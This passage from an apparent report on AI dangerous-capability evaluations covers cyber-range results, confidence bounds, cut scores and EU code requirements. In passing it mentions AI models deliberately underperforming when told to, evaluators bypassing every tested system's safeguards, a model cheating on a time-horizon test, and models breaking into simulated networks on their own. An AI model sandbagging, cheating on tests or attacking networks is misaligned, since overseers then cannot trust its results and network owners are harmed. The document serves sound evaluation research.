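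The Last Ones leaves out much of what makes a real attack hard. It has no defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. A typical run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's earlier comparison of open and closed models. An evaluator could not have predicted that failure from the models' ranking on The Last Ones, which has weaker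 security.

AISI calls the new results a floor, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for this network, where a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help could only have improved the results. But the models might do worse against a real company. AISI had switched off their safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

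The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the range's design, makes a similar distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he also notes that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one, and he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own.

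Some tests use real software instead of a simulation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports one model's results on three suites. Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts at longer scenarios. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the challenges labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

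Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own products. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The companies were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which had been heavily checked, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Defenders made these discoveries, so the results show that the model can find flaws in real code, but not how often attackers would succeed with it.

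### Errors in both directions

A dangerous-capability score can also be too high for the same reasons as an ordinary benchmark score. Models may have seen the items, they can answer some WMDP questions from the answer options alone, and a set-up tuned on the test items will look better than it is. On ordinary tests, the worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on fresh arithmetic problems than on the originals, and GPT-4 scored 11 points lower on fresh questions about misconceptions.

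The understatements that evaluators have measured, such as the jump from 5% to 71% with a new scaffold, are much larger. Overstatement is harder to measure, though, so these results don't show that it is a minor problem in dangerous-capability tests. Anyone with the money can raise a budget and measure what changes, while writing a matched set of new items takes months. Both errors can also occur in the same test, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

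Refusals also lower scores when evaluators count them as failures. Such scores measure the product as released, not what someone could get out of the model by bypassing its safeguards, and AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI found that some could deliberately underperform when told to, though by late 2025 it had no evidence of any doing so unprompted.

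### Very few replications on fresh items

Very few dangerous-capability tests have been replicated with new items matched to the originals, as GSM1k did for GSM8K. None of the biology or cyber tests in this section seems to have a published replication of this kind.

AISI and Irregular came closest to a replication when they found the same effect of larger budgets in two separate private collections of tasks, but they replicated a finding about budgets, not any model's score. Zero Energy is new, but AISI built it to be harder than The Last Ones, so a different result on it doesn't show that the old scores were inflated. A second score for the same model is a replication only if the items are new. Digital Today reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on the hardest narrow tasks in a later AISI evaluation, compared with 73% at first, but the cause of the change is unknown, so the drop isn't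 evidence that scores fall on new tasks.

One likely reason for the shortage is how long tests take to build. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and The Jakarta Post reports that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. An institute in that position will probably spend the next five months on a harder range rather than a second one of the same difficulty. Secrecy is another obstacle, because outsiders can't write matching versions of items they aren't allowed to see. Institutes that hold private items could get around this by setting some aside at random when they first write a test, then running the same models on them later.

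## How to state the uncertainty of a capability threshold

An evaluator deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold usually has one score from one set of tasks. She also needs a cut score, which is supposed to separate systems that need a safeguard from those that don't. Her decision can be wrong because the system's generalised accuracy is above the cut even though its score is below it, or because the cut is too high and systems below it can already do serious harm.

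A longer test reduces the uncertainty about whether a system's accuracy is above the cutoff, but not the uncertainty about whether a system with that accuracy is dangerous. Suppose the results leave a 5% chance that a system's accuracy is above the cutoff. Suppose also that a system above the cutoff has an 80% chance of being dangerous, and that a system below it still has a 20% chance because attackers may find a route that the tasks don't cover. The chance that this system is dangerous is then 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23%. Even a test long enough to prove that its accuracy is below the cutoff would reduce this only to 20%.

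Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a low score is evidence of safety only if any system that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task. They think evaluators who understand the attackers well enough might be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people. They see no way to justify it yet for AI systems acting on their own, which might cause harm by methods no human would use.

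### Where a cut score comes from

Examination boards often set pass marks, or cut scores, with the Angoff method. Each member of an expert panel imagines a borderline candidate, who only just has the required skill, and estimates this candidate's chance of passing each task. The expert's cut score is the average of these estimates, so an expert who estimates 80%, 50% and 20% for three tasks has a cut score of 50%. The panel's cut score is the average of its members' cut scores.

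If ten experts have cut scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 3.2 points. When the errors in the system's score and in the cut are independent, the error in the gap between them is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{score}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{cut}}^2}$$

On a test of 40 independent tasks, the score has a standard error of about 7.9 points, and the panel's disagreement raises the total only to 8.5. But this total leaves out any mistake that all the experts share. For a dangerous capability, they have to imagine a borderline AI system that may never have existed and guess which tasks would be hard for it. NIST found only a weak relation between writers' difficulty ratings and models' results on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that experts are not very good at this.

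*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much AI experts disagree about what AI can do. In the study, 52 experts rated how far current systems could automate various work tasks, with at least two experts rating each task. Their agreement was 0.539 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The tasks came from ordinary jobs, so a panel of weapons specialists might show more or less agreement.

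Evaluators can also give the test to people and use their average score as the threshold. This replaces expert guesses with measurements, but the average still has sampling error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and illustrates it with invented results. In these, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%, and a model averages 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. An evaluator who treated the experts' average as exact could say with 95% confidence that the model scores at least 10 points lower, but accounting for the uncertainty in that average reduces the margin to 5 points.

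A cutoff based on a panel or a human baseline has an advantage over a fixed one. If the test-maker happens to choose easy tasks, people score higher on them too, so the cutoff rises along with the model's score. Comparing people and the model task by task cancels the effect of the difficulty they share, as pairing does when comparing two models. This works only if both attempt the same tasks under similar conditions. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose any differences, such as people answering only the questions in their own field.

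The people chosen for comparison also determine which capability the cutoff marks. In another STREAM example, a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has this skill and leads to further tests. The reasoning is that multiple-choice questions are easier than helping in a real laboratory, so a model that fails the questions probably can't give that help. An easy test is therefore better for ruling out a capability, and a hard, realistic test is better for showing that a model has it.

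The rule in this example doesn't account for chance. On a test of 48 independent questions, a model with a true accuracy of 65% would score below 60% about a fifth of the time. The evaluator could be 95% confident that a model's true accuracy was below 60% only if the model answered no more than 22 questions correctly, a score of 46%.

### Shown to be below, or just not shown to be above

Suppose a system passes 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%, and the cut is 50%. The one-sided 95% bounds are

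$$\text{lower} = x - 1.645\,\text{SE}, \qquad \text{upper} = x + 1.645\,\text{SE}$$

where $x$ is the score. With a standard error of 7.9 points, the lower bound is 32% and the upper bound about 58%. If the tasks come in families and the design effect doubles the variance, the upper bound rises to 63%. The evaluator has not shown that the system's accuracy is above 50%, but she has not shown that it is below 50% either.

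The statement "there is no evidence the system exceeds the threshold" would be true here, but it would give the reader very little information. A test with only two tasks would support the same statement whatever the result, because the lower bound would be 22% even if the system passed both.

The multiplier is 1.645 rather than the usual 1.96 because only an error in one direction affects the decision. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026), a study of how factories approve manufactured parts, explains that 1.96 leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side, while 1.645 leaves 5% on the side that matters. More than 11% of the 880 part dimensions measured in the study were close enough to the approval threshold for errors of this size or larger. AI systems may be near a threshold even more often, since evaluators tend to focus on the next level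 that systems have not yet reached.

To rule out 50% with an observed score of 45%, the evaluator needs an upper bound 5 points above the score:

$$n = 0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1.645}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 270$$

That is 270 independent tasks, or about 540 if the design effect is 2. Even with that many tasks, a system whose true accuracy is 45% will score above 45% about half the time, and the test will then fail to rule out 50%. For an 80% chance of ruling it out, she needs a little over 600 independent tasks.

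*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) sorts results by whether the whole interval is above a threshold, below it, or overlaps it. A capability report could use the same groups, and many small tests would end up in the third. If the safeguard applies to systems in that third group, the developer has a reason to pay for a longer test that could show the system is below the threshold, whereas a short test works in the developer's favour if the safeguard applies only once somebody shows that the system is above it.

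### Zero successes, and ten runs on one task

If a system's true success rate is $p$, it will fail all of $n$ independent tasks with probability $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided upper bound after no successes is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 0 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 14%. The two-sided 95% exact interval ends at 17% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. The one-sided bound falls below 5% after 59 straight failures and below 1% after 299.

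An upper bound of 14% may be reassuring if the harm requires reliable success, but not if an attacker can try thousands of times. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which concerns the reliability of systems built from AI agents, sensibly recommends that evaluators report the upper bound their sample supports when it can't support the very low rate they hoped to show.

By the same arithmetic, a system that passes all $n$ tasks has a lower bound of $0.05^{1/n}$ on its accuracy, which is 79% for 13 tasks. Before running a 13-task test, an evaluator can therefore work out that even a perfect score can't establish an accuracy above 80%.

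If a system succeeds on 3 of 10 tasks drawn at random, the exact 95% interval for its accuracy on the population of tasks is about 7% to 65%. If the 3 successes instead come from ten runs on one task, like the first completions of AISI's range The Last Ones, the same interval covers only the success rate on that task. The evaluator can't use those runs to estimate performance on other tasks, because a sample of one task gives no information about how much tasks vary. Three successes still show that the system can complete this particular task, which may be all that some thresholds require.

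The difference between runs and tasks is easy to overlook. The result in STREAM's invented example comes from ten runs of what appears to be a 48-question test. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points, which by itself gives a margin of 5.1 points, almost exactly the 5.2 in the example. The interval therefore seems to describe benchmark accuracy on those 48 questions. For generalised accuracy, the margin could be as large as 14 points if the questions are independent and most of the variation is between questions.

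### What a missed alarm and a false alarm cost

A missed alarm leaves a dangerous system without a safeguard. A false alarm imposes the safeguard on a system that doesn't need it, which might delay a useful product or block security researchers doing legitimate work. If $P$ is the chance that the system is above the cut, the safeguard is worth its cost when

$$P > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

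where $C_{\text{false}}$ and $C_{\text{miss}}$ are the costs of the two errors. If a missed alarm costs nine times as much as a false one, the safeguard should apply whenever $P$ is above 10%.

To turn this into a score, the evaluator subtracts $k$ standard errors from the cut and applies the safeguard to any system that scores above the result. The table uses a cut of 50% and assumes that she had no strong view of the system's accuracy beforehand, that the errors follow a bell curve, and that the tasks are independent.

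| Cost of a missed alarm, relative to a false one | Chance that justifies the safeguard | $k$ | Trigger score, 40 tasks | Trigger score, 270 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 1.28 | 40% | 46% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 37% | 45% |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 32% | 43% |

An evaluator who uses a one-sided 95% bound out of habit acts as if a missed alarm were 19 times as bad as a false one. That ratio seems far too low for tests of help with biological weapons, and it may be too high for tests of help with minor cyber offences.

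*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses a margin of the same form in manufacturing, but adds it to the threshold instead of subtracting it, because a part has to score above the threshold to gain approval. As in the table, the margin is largest when the sample is small.

Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a missed biological attack, so the ratio will always be partly a guess. Stating that guess is still better than hiding it in a choice of confidence level. A very high ratio also shows when a test is too short to be useful. With a ratio of 99 and only ten tasks, the trigger score is 13%, so a system that passed just two tasks would need the safeguard.

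These margins cover only random variation in the choice of tasks and in the result of each attempt. The evaluator has to add a further margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test, and she can't calculate its size from standard errors. She can get some idea from experiments. If the last doubling of the token budget added 4 points to the score, for example, a margin of less than 4 points for elicitation would be hard to defend.

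### Testing again during development

Developers usually test several versions of a system before releasing it. Under METR's (2025) template safety framework, developers should define trigger points for lighter and fuller evaluations throughout development and deployment. Repeated testing raises or lowers the error rates, depending on the decision rule.

Suppose a safeguard is triggered whenever a system scores 50% or more on a test of 40 fresh tasks. A system with a true accuracy of 45% has a 32% chance of causing a false alarm on one test and an 85% chance of causing at least one in five tests. Repeated testing also makes missed alarms much rarer. A system with a true accuracy of 55% scores below 50% on a single test about 21% of the time, but almost never does so on all five.

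The danger is greater under a rule that clears a system as soon as one test rules out the capability. With one-sided 95% bounds, a system exactly at the cut has a 5% chance of being mistakenly cleared on each test and a 23% chance over five tests. A developer can prevent this increase by counting every test, including those that did not clear the system, and dividing the 5% among them. With five tests, each gets 1%, and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.33.

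All these figures apply only if each test uses new tasks. If the developer reuses the same 40 tasks, most of the error is the same in all five tests, so repeating the test changes the error rates less. But reusing tasks gives the developer more chances to tune the system to them.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance* points out that when a claim covers several intervals together, the allowed error must be divided among them. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that the bounds on eight capabilities are all correct should allow each bound only an eighth of the 5% error. She can allow each the full 5% if she clears a system only when all eight capabilities test below their cuts, because a system over the cut on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that test.

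Capability can also grow between tests. If a system's score has been rising by 3 points a month and the next test is two months away, the margin should include another 6 points. This assumes steady progress, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that nobody can yet predict how much more training it takes to get from the first warning signs to the dangerous capability.

### What NIST and the EU code ask for

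In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST invited comments until 31 March on a draft called AI 800-2. The draft contains voluntary practices for automatically scored tests of language models and agents. They cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on this draft. It recommends statistically robust human baselines but does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not specify how certain an evaluator must be before calling a system safe.

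The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further. It applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models who choose to sign it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers have a strong reason to sign because regulators will presume that those who follow the code comply with the EU's AI Act.

Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological faults. Developers might show it with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, and steps to keep test data out of training. They might show external validity by documenting how diverse the test environment is and how it differs from the real world.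 Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These requirements cover most of the right subjects but set no sample size, confidence level or error rate. A developer could achieve perfect reproducibility by rerunning the same 40 tasks, which would show nothing about new tasks. Generalised accuracy falls partly under internal validity, through sample size, and partly under external validity, through the diversity of the test environment. A developer could treat sample size and diversity as optional, because the code offers them only as examples of evidence.

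The appendix's more specific rules on elicitation require evaluators to at least match the skills of the attackers they are worried about and to give the model at least the tools it will have in normal use. Evaluators must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations and calls for enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score.

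Developers who sign the code must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for weak elicitation, later improvements in capability, safeguards that might fail, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The last item is unusual and useful, because it would require developers to check their earlier conclusions. The code gives no formula for the margin, but developers must describe and justify it in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what the tasks look like, but not to check their quality. If 10% of the tasks are faulty, five samples will include a faulty one only 41% of the time.

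Chance matters most in the code's exemption from external evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on every relevant benchmark, within a "negligible margin of error". With five independent benchmarks and no allowance for chance, a model exactly as capable as the earlier one would meet this condition only about 3% of the time. With an allowance of two standard errors on each benchmark, it would pass 89% of the time, but a model whose true accuracy was one standard error higher on every benchmark would also pass 42% of the time. The code asks for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" here too, which is a reason to use a smaller allowance or longer benchmarks.

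### "Cannot rule out" and other developers' decisions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic worded their threshold decisions differently from the results of a statistical test. They said they "cannot rule out" a capability, designated a model as a precaution, or relied on expert judgement.

"Cannot rule out" corresponds to an upper bound at or above the cutoff. It is a reasonable basis for a safeguard when a missed alarm would do much more harm than a false one, and precautionary designations rest on the same reasoning. But whether an evaluator can rule out a capability depends on the test as well as the model. A system that failed every task on a five-task test would have an upper bound of 45%, so the evaluator could not rule out an accuracy of 40%. Readers need the upper bound, or at least a description of the missing evidence, to tell how close the developer came to ruling out the capability.

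Expert judgement mainly addresses the second uncertainty, whether the cutoff marks the capability that matters. It can also replace an unreliable measurement, as when METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol without relying much on its time horizon. A fixed cutoff of, say, 40 hours would have given opposite results depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

Readers also need to know which success rate a developer compared with the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation reported for models from eight developers with the EU code's requirements. The weapons-related results it lists include some for "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A system with a 20% chance of success on every attempt would score 67% on pass@5, so it would be below a 50% threshold on single attempts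 but above it on pass@5. Pass@5 is the better measure if an attacker can try several times and recognise a success.

### Judgement or rules fixed in advance

The case for a holistic decision is that no single test is a good enough basis for it. Tests saturate, contain faulty items and give models chances to cheat, and a developer may discover these problems only after seeing the results. A rule written for last year's test may therefore rely on a score that is no longer meaningful. Expert interviews, trials with people and signs of misuse may also conflict with the score. The EU code requires open-ended testing and allows developers to express risk in words instead of numbers.

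One argument for fixed rules is that the company judging the evidence also wants to release the model, often on a tight schedule, and can find a reassuring explanation for almost any result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that evaluators should agree on thresholds when they design a test, not while they run it, and that experts should be able to agree on whether a result exceeds the threshold. Its example is malicious code that can spread inside a network and has a high probability of going undetected by standard security software. Experts could still disagree about whether a result exceeds this threshold, because it doesn't define "high probability" with a number.

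To fully meet the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, a report must give the score ranges that would rule a capability in or out and state whether the evaluators chose them before or after the test. This doesn't force anyone to follow the ranges, but it lets outsiders see when a developer has changed them.

Barnett and Thiergart ask for much more. They want developers to publish and justify every assumption behind a claim of safety, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. Since they believe that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, their rule would probably stop most frontier development today. A narrower rule would let development continue but keep safeguards in place until the developer had justified the assumptions.

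The EU code partly favors fixed rules. Developers must define measurable risk tiers in a written framework, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must confirm this framework at least two weeks before they put the model on the market, according to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. By then they may already have seen the test results, so the deadline doesn't prevent them from choosing a tier that suits those results. However, they must give a dated explanation for later changes to the framework.

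A fixed rule and expert judgement can work together if experts may add safeguards but not waive any that the rule requires. The developer sets the rule's cutoff, margin and treatment of cheating before the test. Allowing experts only to add safeguards will produce more false alarms, and a plainly broken test will occasionally lead to a pointless safeguard that stays until somebody repairs the test. These drawbacks are worth accepting when a missed alarm would be much worse than a false one.

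### A model statement of a threshold result

Several of STREAM's 28 reporting criteria concern the conclusion rather than the test. To meet them, developers report what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong, how long evaluators had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. Developers can withhold dangerous details if they show them to an independent body that confirms in the report that it has seen them. Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card would also explain what a higher score means.

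The statement below is for a hypothetical system and a hypothetical cyber test. The system scores 10 points below the cutoff but still gets the safeguard.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The evaluators have not ruled out that the system reaches the threshold, so the safeguard applies. |
| Cut score | A panel of ten experts set it at 50% before the first test. Its standard error is 2 points. |
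| Population of tasks | Tasks that the same six authors would write about breaking into small company networks. |
| Sampling and families | The evaluators drew 50 families at random from a much larger private pool and used all four tasks in each, 200 in total. |
| Attempts and score | The system made three attempts at each task and succeeded in 40% of them. |
| Elicitation | The evaluators tuned the scaffold on 60 tasks from other families. They used a version of the model without refusal training and allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. The last doubling of this budget added 3 points. |
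| Exposure checks | The authors wrote every task after the model's training cutoff, and the evaluators found no copied solutions in the transcripts. Nobody outside the developer has searched the training data. |
| Interval | The 95% interval for generalised accuracy is 32% to 48%, with a standard error of 4 points clustered by family. After allowing for error in the cut, the evaluators are 95% confident that the system is at least 2.6 points below it. |
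| Margin | The rule, fixed before the test, requires at least 5 points, to cover better elicitation and progress before the next test. |
| Earlier tests | This is the first full test of the system, and the evaluators have discarded no results. |
| Untested assumptions | Systems that fail these tasks would also fail against real networks. Attackers would not spend more than 50 million tokens per attempt. Tasks by other authors would give similar results. |
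| What would change the conclusion | A new test that puts the system at least 5 points below the cut with 95% confidence. If the score stayed at 40%, this would take just over 150 families of four tasks. |
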